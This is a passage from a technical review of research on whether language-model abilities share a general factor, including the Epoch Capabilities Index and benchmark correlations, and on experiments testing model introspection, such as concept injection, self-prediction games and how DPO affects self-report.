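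The three factors in the 2023 study were comprehension, reasoning, and "language modelling", meaning raw next-word prediction. Models with instruction tuning tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). These opposite correlations are some evidence for more than one ability. However, the three-factor model fitted the data badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The study also tested only 29 language models, which is very few for 27 tasks. None of them was newer than March 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

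Maimon and colleagues labelled their eight factors as skills, such as understanding long documents, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Their result conflicts with a general factor less than it seems to, because they assumed that the skills are uncorrelated, and their method therefore spreads any general ability over all eight. They also kept every factor that accounted for more variance than a single average test, subject to a target of 85% of the total. The first rule is lax and would typically keep more than a dozen factors from purely random scores for 60 models on 44 tests. The team reports that the structure survived changes to the tasks and models, but does not claim that eight is the only correct number.

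Krakauer's 90% could be inflated for a different reason. Later models do better at nearly everything, so test scores would correlate even if the abilities behind them were unrelated. When Krakauer removed the linear effect of release date, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, so the passage of time accounts for only part of the correlation.

Krakauer also argues that specialised abilities lie beneath the general one. After he removed the first component, the ten correlations between the five tests averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, which he takes as a sign of hidden group factors. But the average would be close to this even if the remaining scores were pure noise. The five tests count nearly equally in the component, so each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and five scores that add up to zero and have equal variances must have an average correlation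 of −1/4.

The scores adjusted for release date are better evidence that the benchmarks fall into groups. GSM8K correlates at 0.90 with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and GPQA correlates at 0.86 with MATH, a set of competition math problems. But GSM8K and GPQA correlate at only 0.47.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the least secure finding. On four tests, the first component's share drops from 92% among models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those from after September 2024. The later group has only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, and some of the tests had become so easy that little variation was left to analyse.

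The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement between these studies, as the *ADELE technical blog* argues. If the tests are all similar, factor analysis will find one ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor and concluded from it that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

Even a clear general factor wouldn't show that models have one general mechanism. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are thousands of independent skills, each test draws on a random half of them, and a test's score is the sum of the skills it draws on. Any two tests will then share about half their skills and correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though there is no general ability in the example.

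### What a single index assumes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and is the one-factor model with a separate slope for each benchmark:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=s\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

*C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*ᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*ᵦ is its slope. The team fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Assuming a single ability lets the team estimate the rest and compare two models that never took the same test, because other models' scores link the tests.

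Ho and colleagues chose to represent ability with one number for simplicity, though they say it is "of course not the case" that one number captures everything. The number still predicts scores fairly well, with an average *R*² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks. The figure is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises such correlations.

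A single index works badly for highly specialised models, which Epoch AI notes may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own fields. The size of the gaps on the scale also depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Stretching the scale would change the distances between the points where tasks cross 50% as capability rises, but not the order in which they cross.

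To see what the index misses, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ran a principal component analysis on the underlying scores. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second, which was borderline significant, was high for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI.

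Many of the scores in the analysis were missing and had to be estimated from similar models. This could make the data look more orderly than they are, so the exact shares may be somewhat inaccurate.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

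### Crossed results among recent models

Epoch AI has since measured these uneven profiles more directly. Its method, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude were above their general index in software engineering and below it in mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics gap was less than a point.

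The residuals in the study by Ho and colleagues show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing problems in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared the scores of 34 models from ten developers on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. The scores correlated at 0.72, so each accounts for about half the variance in the other. On average, Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on GPQA than their SWE-bench scores would predict, while Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. Amin describes the two capabilities as reinforcing each other, but the correlation would also arise if every developer had worked on both separately.

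Amin's data include pairs of models that look crossed:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 63.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 73.3% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 9.5 points below Claude Haiku 4.5 on coding but 13 points above it on science, and each difference is about three standard errors. If the scores are comparable, a single general ability can't explain both differences. o1 trails Claude Haiku 4.5 by 32 points on coding, but this comparison is weaker evidence because o1's 7-point lead on GPQA could be due to chance.

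The scores may not be entirely comparable. Developers reported most of them themselves, and results on SWE-bench depend heavily on the software that lets a model read files and run code. Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses at test time. Giving GPT-5.4 more computation raised its GPQA score relative to its coding score by 7.8 points, with no change to its parameters. Some of the difference between two profiles may therefore come from the test settings rather than from what the models learned. The crossed pattern is more convincing for Claude as a family, because it recurs across many benchmarks and several generations.

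### Hard tasks and uneven models

A model's uneven scores may reflect differences in the difficulty of the tests rather than in its abilities. The ARC-AGI tests, a series of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, illustrate this. In February 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2, in which the model works out the rule behind a few coloured grids, was 84.6%. A month later, the best score by a frontier model on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small unfamiliar games without instructions, was about 0.5%. By September the best ARC-AGI-3 score had reached 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects models to the test.

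One factor can explain all three figures. If both tests have a slope of 1, ARC-AGI-3 is 7 units harder than ARC-AGI-2, and the best models gained almost 6 units between March and September. But the figures fit just as well if developers trained their models specifically for interactive puzzles. The same models' scores on unrelated tests would help distinguish these explanations. Those scores should have risen by the amount their own curves predict if general ability rose that much, and by much less if the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from targeted training.

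Work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows that capabilities can emerge far apart in time without a crossed pattern. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the time human professionals take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On software and research tasks, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) summarises the comparison across fields, in which horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but grew at similar rates.

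A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the doubling time is seven months, a model would manage a one-hour on-screen task three to four years after a one-hour programming task. If it is four months, the delay would be about two years. A one-factor model predicts parallel growth with a constant gap for a harder field, but two separate abilities would show the same pattern if developers improved them at the same pace.

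METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI capabilities as "jagged" relative to humans, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the same tasks were hard for every model, their capabilities could be extremely jagged by human standards and a single factor could still fit their scores perfectly.

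The reasons models fail in a hard field can help show whether that field needs its own ability. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, agents mostly have the basic skills of clicking and writing code, but they fail because they lose information they gathered earlier, act on a screen that has since changed, don't know the conventions of a specialised field, or submit work without correcting errors they had already noticed. In one task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Reacting to a changing screen is fairly specific to computer use, but keeping track of information and checking one's work matter in almost any long task.

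Some long tasks are within reach, however. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Some of these programs are tens of thousands of lines long. The best score as of July 2026 was 56%.

Targeted training could explain part of the difference between programming and other long tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites Wei's rule of thumb that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do the task. Code is unusually easy to verify because a developer can run it. Models could therefore become capable in a field early because it suits reinforcement learning, even if the field is no easier in other ways and draws on no separate ability.

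Epoch AI suggests testing for a deep general ability with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, to see whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of one model, giving only one extra practice in a single field, and comparing them on everything else. Higher scores across unrelated fields would support a shared ability, but if scores rose only in the practiced field, the general component would look more like the result of developers working on everything at once.

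## Whether self-related abilities rise together across models

If language models used a single self-model for many self-related tasks, a model that does well on one of them should tend to do well on the others. A general ability that raises every score would produce the same pattern, so scores that rise together would be weak evidence for a self-model. Diverging scores would be more informative, provided that the tests measure what researchers think they do.

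### Four abilities and early tests of them

Researchers cite four self-related abilities as signs of a self-model: calibrated confidence, self-prediction, describing learned behaviour and detecting an injected concept. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test for injected concepts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which also reviews early work on the other three abilities.

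A model has calibrated confidence if, for example, it is right on about 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a 70% chance. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were reasonably well calibrated when the answer options came in a suitable format. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to make risky choices, and it answered "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries.

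None of these studies gave all four tests to the same models, so a comparison across models has to draw on several later experiments.

### Concept injection in Claude models

To make a vector for a concept such as dust, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this vector to the model's activations at one layer while it answered a different prompt:

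$$h' = h + \alpha\,v_{\text{dust}}$$

Here *h* is the original activation and *α* sets the strength. The new prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts", then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect an injection, and named the concept. The claim had to come before any mention of the concept, because an injected vector tends to make a model talk about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words.

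Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial with the "ocean" vector, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey compared nine released Claude models on this task and three others:

| Task | Strongest models | Best layer in Opus 4.1 |
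|---|---|---|
| Detect and name an injected concept | Opus 4 and 4.1 | About two-thirds of the way through |
| Name a concept injected over a sentence, and also copy the sentence | Opus 4 and 4.1, with all models well above chance | The same layer |
| Tell intended words from words forced into its reply | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Slightly over halfway |
| Represent a word internally when told to think about it | All models, with older ones typically responding more to the instruction | Not comparable |

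For the third task, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Models usually called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector before the forced word, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced word had no such effect, so the answer depended partly on the model's earlier activations.

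The evidence that self-related abilities rise together is mixed. Opus 4 and 4.1 lead on three of the four tasks, but the other seven models' performance on the first task did not closely track their general capability, and the fourth task shows almost the opposite trend. The best layer differs between tasks, which Lindsey takes as a sign of different mechanisms. He thinks several narrow circuits are the simplest explanation of his results. The layer differences are only moderate evidence for separate mechanisms, because a single representation could draw on information from more than one layer.

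### Confidence and self-prediction in two games

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models act on information about themselves, because a model can describe itself convincingly from its training text alone.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model with a usable sense of its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman measured how strongly each model's decisions correlated with its success on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for clues such as topic and length. Newer models generally did better, but no correlation exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. When he used the uncertainty in a model's token probabilities instead of its earlier success, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5.

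In the Second Chance Game, the prompt states that the model's earlier answer was wrong, without showing it, and asks for a different one. To change its answer reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said. Some answers change anyway, so Ackerman compared the rate of change *c* with the rate after a neutral message that the answer had been lost:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

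A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% in the game has a lift of 0.375. Perfect self-prediction would give a lift of 1.

Newer and larger models tended to do better on this game too, but a model can also raise its score by guessing, choosing implausible options or answering more randomly. Ackerman checked for these strategies in 12 models, counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions. He concludes that the skill of predicting one's answers is separate from that of judging one's confidence, and rarer. However, the checks relied on token probabilities, so they left out GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other models.

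Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better than Opus 4.1 in the Delegate Game but worse at detecting injected concepts in Lindsey's experiments, which a single ability can't easily explain. In the game, Sonnet 3.5 was the only model that delegated well enough for its team to beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on a set of short factual questions. Opus 4.1 did poorly at the game but was one of the two best models at detecting injected concepts.

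Differences in models' willingness to do these tasks may explain some of this. OpenAI's models were reluctant to delegate even to good teammates, and Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Post-training can therefore change how models rank on these tests without changing what they could do if they cooperated.

### When the model does not know what has changed

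*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game in which characters move objects between containers and enter or leave the room. Suppose the player sees an apple go into a box and then leaves while others stay in the room. If the player has to name the contents of the box, it should ask a teammate, because someone may have moved the apple. The player loses half a point for asking and earns one point for a correct answer. A player that stayed in the room gains nothing by asking.

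Ackerman tested 28 models. Without written reasoning, none did notably better than chance at recognising their own ignorance, although the best recent ones matched a small group of people at tracking what a teammate knew. Scores for self-knowledge did not correlate with scores on any other task, with general ability or with release date.

The lack of correlations is weaker evidence for a separate ability than it seems. Nearly every model performs at chance, so there is little real variation in self-knowledge to correlate with anything. In a follow-up with seven fairly capable models, five scored exactly 50%, which a model can get by always choosing the same action. A single general ability would give similar results if this task were too hard for all the models. There is better evidence that self-knowledge lags behind knowledge of others, because the two tasks use the same game and require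 similar inferences.

In the follow-up, when the prompt listed what each player knew, the average score on self-knowledge rose from 53% to 92%, so most of the models could choose the right action once they had this information. In another test, six models answered direct questions about whether they or their teammate knew the contents. Their accuracy was 95% for questions about the teammate but only 62% for questions about themselves.

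When models reasoned in writing, some reached human-level scores on self-knowledge, and scores rose with general ability. Whether self-knowledge appears independent of general ability therefore depends heavily on how researchers run the test. The game also measures a limited kind of self-knowledge, since the prompt contains all the facts the model needs about a character called "you". It tests whether a model can take that character's perspective, but not whether it can report its own activations.

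### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π*, by Naphade and colleagues, introduces Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks that models do without written reasoning. The models predict a particular word of their own reply, predict what they would choose in an ethical dilemma if they reasoned about it first, pick which of five versions of a question led to their reply, and write clues to help a fresh copy of the same model guess a secret word.

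Llama 3.3 70B came first on both prediction tasks. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average because it scored 61% at picking the right question, well ahead of GPT-4o in second place with 47%. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the tasks capture distinct abilities. The published scores of the ten models give these rank correlations:

| | Predicting words | Predicting choices | Picking the question |
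|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting choices | 0.58 | | |
| Picking the question | 0.37 | 0.37 | |
| Writing clues | −0.48 | −0.10 | 0.12 |

With only ten models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. None does, so the scores can't show whether the abilities rise together. The clue task is especially uninformative because every model scored above 90%.

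Self-prediction is also difficult to isolate in the ethical dilemmas. When asked to predict its eventual choice, GPT-5.2 gave probabilities closer to its choices after reasoning than when asked to answer immediately. Naphade and colleagues say this "definitively shows" access to long-term behaviour. But in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. More careful analysis could bring the answer closer to the reasoned choice without any self-model.

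### Larger models and a small amount of training

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested open Llama and Gemma models by injecting a vector into one sentence of a list and asking the model which sentence it was. At the best combination of injection layer and strength, larger models generally did better, and every model above one billion parameters beat chance. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama models on examples of the same task.

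| Llama model | Best setting, 5 sentences | Average setting, 10 sentences | Average after fine-tuning, 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | at or below 20% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | about 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | about 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

*(Chance is 20% with 5 sentences and 10% with 10.)*

Larger models do much better at the best setting but only slightly better on average. After fine-tuning, the order reverses and the smallest model does best. A model's size therefore doesn't determine whether it can do this task, although fine-tuning may have taught the ability rather than revealed it.

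Hahami and colleagues also report that the training carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger. The smallest model's average score on that task rose from 30% to 52%, which is about chance (50%), though it reached 100% at its best settings.

### Whether an outside observer could do as well

You can know you are hungry without watching yourself look for food, whereas other people have to infer it from what you do or say. Philosophers call this way of knowing *privileged access*. Without it, an accurate self-report might come from evidence anyone could use.

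*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. A self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues consider this definition too weak. They require a process that is more reliable than any available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less.

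One example is *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a system picks each token from the model's probabilities. A model can read its own text, notice that it is erratic, and correctly report a high temperature. This satisfies the lightweight definition, but models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models' temperatures. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, another model could make the same inference from the text.

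The objection also affects Binder's result. Lindsey describes further work in which Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. A model resembles itself more than any other, so it may predict itself well for that reason alone. The same explanation could apply to Introspect-Bench, where models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.02). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

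Concept injection provides the best reply. The prompt text is the same with or without an injection, so a reader can't tell from it whether one took place. If the model reports the injected concept before its output has mentioned it, it must have used something internal. The temperature result doesn't contradict this. Temperature acts on the probabilities after the network has computed them, so it is a poor test of whether models can report their activations.

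### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 5% chance on questions whose answer is no, and an injection adds 4 to the log-odds of "yes". The chance rises to 74% whatever the question, so when the question is about injected thoughts, the model would appear to have detected the injection.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that this shift explained all the apparent detection in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the later fine-tuning study, the shift was almost identical for questions about injected thoughts and questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

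The same Llama model could still identify which of ten sentences contained an injection with up to 88% accuracy, and pick the stronger of two injections 83% of the time. A general preference for "yes" can't help with either task. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected the vector in later layers, so Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection. Lindsey also tested Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. The bias therefore undermines yes-or-no results in small models much more than his results for Claude.

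### Detecting an injection without knowing what it was

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Llama, at its best layer, claimed to detect an injection in 32% of usable trials but named the right concept in only 13%. Of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

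Lederman and Mahowald tested whether detection and identification are separate by putting the concept word in the model's earlier reply, so that it said "Bread." instead of "Ok." before the question. This improved identification more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, identification rose by up to 18 points and detection by up to 11. The word alone never made either model claim an injection. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, and that correct names come mainly from the injected vector pushing the model to talk about the concept.

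They also found some of the "yes" bias in Qwen. At one setting, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, although it claimed to detect injected thoughts more often.

If they are right, Lindsey's 20% success rate combines two processes, and a difference between models could come from either one. Lederman and Mahowald still count the detection as introspection. They compare it to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's influential account of human self-report, in which people can detect something unusual in their own processing but make up an explanation of what it was. The models may still be partly sensitive to content, since Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did better with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" than with other words.

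### An injected thought or any unusual state

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. All of a model's answers depend on its activations, including ones that aren't considered introspective, such as whether a film review is positive. They also require *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations. A simple rule that reports tampering whenever activations are unusually large could detect injections without second-order computation.

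A variation on Lindsey's experiment added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept but nothing was injected into its activations. Four open models still often reported an injection, even when told to distinguish injection from prompting. This suggests that the models were responding to an unusual state, whatever its cause.

A second experiment tested a task in which models learn from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the model had processed it in context. These classifiers matched the models' own predictions, so success on the task doesn't require access to later activations. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' scores fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more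 common label. This second result is weaker evidence against models having access to their own states, because a model might have access to meaningful states without being able to report an arbitrary combination of activations.

The best replies come from studies of the mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how a model detects an injected concept. The concept activates features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress later features that otherwise make the model output "No". This process is more complex than a single cutoff, but it could still be a test for anything unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it.

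*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some support for this view. The components that detect anomalies also helped fine-tuned models report signals that arose without an injection. The overlap was only moderate, and the study doesn't settle whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to the claim that models monitor their own states as such, but it doesn't show that the detection mechanism is useless for self-report.

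### Traces of an injection in an untrained network

Asking a model to locate an injection avoids the "yes" bias, but the task may require very little access to the model's internal computation. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's internal representation of one of nine sentences. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model itself was right 89.6% of the time.

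The same kind of probe was 37% accurate on the untrained network, compared with 11% by chance. Information about the location therefore spreads to later tokens because of how transformers work, without any learned ability to inspect the network. The injected vector was also very strong, at four times the length of a typical activation. When the researchers moved an equally strong injection from layer 0 to layer 6, the fully trained model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, so comparisons between models can depend heavily on where the injection occurs.

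Rubin and colleagues say that their findings limit what success on this task can show about other kinds of self-report, but don't rule out introspection. A probe is trained on hundreds of labelled examples to find the trace, whereas the model has to connect an ordinary question to the trace without such examples. Early in pretraining, the probe could already find the altered sentence almost every time while the model's answers were still at chance, so the model had yet to learn to use the trace in its answer.

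## When self-report appears during training

Olmo 3 32B learns to locate a strong injection before any post-training. In the test by Rubin and colleagues, its answers were at chance after 8.4 billion tokens but mostly right by the end of base training. The ability to say whether anything was injected at all seems to come later.

### Concept injection at each stage

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues ran the concept-injection test on the base, SFT, DPO and final post-RL versions of Olmo 3.1 32B, an update of Olmo 3. They used Lindsey's original 50 concepts and told the model that half the trials contained an injected thought. A second language model judged whether each reply claimed to notice one.

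A high rate of such claims proves little by itself, so the team subtracted the rate of false claims:

$$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{injection}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{no injection})$$

A model scores zero if it claims to notice something equally often with and without an injection. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B did almost exactly this, claiming to notice something on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one.

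Olmo's base model also made many false claims. After SFT, the model's discrimination was −11.5 points, meaning it claimed to notice injections more often when there were none than when there were. After DPO, discrimination was +9.8 points and false claims had fallen to about zero. The ability was still weak, since the DPO model detected the injection and named the right concept on only 3.5% of injected trials.

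The negative score after SFT may partly come from the judging. The judge counted incoherent replies as failures to detect, and strong injections can make a model incoherent. If a model says "yes" in half of its coherent replies, with or without an injection, and injections garble a fifth of its replies, the judge will count a "yes" in 40% of trials with an injection and 50% of trials without one, a difference of −10 points.

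### Which part of DPO matters

If *y*₊ is the better answer in a pair and *y*₋ the worse one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log s\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

where *π* is the probability the model gives an answer, *π*ref is the probability from a frozen copy, *s* is the logistic function, and *β* sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the copy. The loss falls when the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one.

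To find out which component matters, Macar and colleagues used LoRA to train the SFT model in several ways on 5,000 of Olmo's ordinary preference pairs.

| Training | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also compares the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO applied to the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 |
| DPO with the better and worse answers randomly swapped | +0.6 |
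| SFT on the better answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the better answers, kept close to the frozen copy | −15.6 |
| SFT on the worse answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |

Training on good answers alone is evidently not enough, because SFT on the same better answers leaves the model worse than chance. The frozen copy isn't essential either. Macar and colleagues conclude that contrastive training, in which the model compares two answers, is the main cause. The comparison also has to favour the better answer reliably, because the effect disappears with the swapped pairs, which have the same contrastive form but no consistent direction.

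The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Discrimination stayed at +8.3 or higher when any one domain, such as code or mathematics, was left out. Multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9, as much as the full mixture. Macar and colleagues say that every domain is sufficient on its own, but this is doubtful for safety data, which gave +3.8 with an uncertainty of 2.7.

The effect also depends on the training settings. With *β* at 0.5 instead of 0.1, standard DPO produced no discrimination in Olmo (−0.3). On Gemma's base model, the best setting reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model, so something else in Google's post-training must account for most of Gemma's ability. Macar and colleagues don't know how contrastive training produces the change.

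### Noticing an injection and naming it

Macar and colleagues mainly used Gemma 3 27B to study how an injection suppresses the features that favour the answer "No". To test naming separately, they wrote the start of the model's reply, a claim to have detected a thought, and let the model fill in the concept.

Gemma detected injections best in the middle layers, while its naming of the injected concept kept improving towards the late layers. Resetting the most important "No" features to their no-injection values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Most of the information needed to name the concept therefore reaches the output by another route. This makes sense because a "bread" vector makes the model more likely to say "bread" but doesn't represent the fact that something was injected.

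The "No" features respond to injections much more weakly in Gemma's base model than in the finished one. This fits the idea that post-training builds part of the detection mechanism, although the evidence about DPO comes from a different model, Olmo.

The finished model can also do more than its ordinary answers suggest. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, added at every step, on 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 75 points with no false claims. Refusal training appears to hide part of the ability.

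### A new ability or a stricter answer

DPO could improve a model's reports by making it better at sensing injections or by making it slower to say "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{injection}) = \Phi(d - c), \qquad P(\text{claim} \mid \text{no injection}) = \Phi(-c)$$

where *d* is the model's sensitivity, *c* is how much evidence it needs before it says "yes", and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a sensitivity of 1 and *c* at 0, a model makes correct claims on 84% of injected trials and false claims on 50% of the others. Raising *c* to 2 changes these to 16% and 2%. Discrimination falls from 34 points to 14, though sensitivity hasn't changed.

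Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues found that DPO had mainly this second effect in a related test on Olmo 3.1 32B (*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, 2026). They randomly disturbed the model's activations on one sentence, either by setting some values to zero (*dropout*) or by adding noise, instead of injecting a concept. Neither disturbance has a meaning, so neither pushes the model towards a particular word.

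When Fornasiere and colleagues asked whether a sentence had been perturbed, the base model answered at chance. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it said "yes" more often as the perturbation grew stronger, so it already had some sensitivity before direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO then made the model say "yes" less often, whether or not the sentence had been perturbed. It reduced "yes" answers even more on questions with no right answer, such as whether an earlier coin flip had landed on heads, but didn't change them on plain factual questions. The researchers conclude that DPO made the model more reluctant to say "yes" under uncertainty without making it less sensitive.

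This weakens the claim that DPO creates the ability to detect changes in activations, but it doesn't fully explain the concept-injection results. In the simple model above, a stricter criterion can't turn negative discrimination into positive, because any sensitivity makes claims more common with an injection than without one. Incoherent replies could hide that sensitivity in the SFT model only if there were many. If its sensitivity were 1 and it made false claims half the time, more than half of its replies under injection would have to be incoherent to produce a discrimination of −11.5. DPO therefore probably added some sensitivity to injected concepts, and counting the incoherent replies at each stage would help determine how much.

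The date of emergence therefore depends on what the model has to report:

| What Olmo has to report | First stage with clear success | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Which of nine sentences contained a strong injection | Base model | Rubin and colleagues |
| Which of two sentences contained dropout or noise | Base model | Fornasiere and colleagues |
| Whether one sentence contained dropout or noise | SFT | Fornasiere and colleagues |
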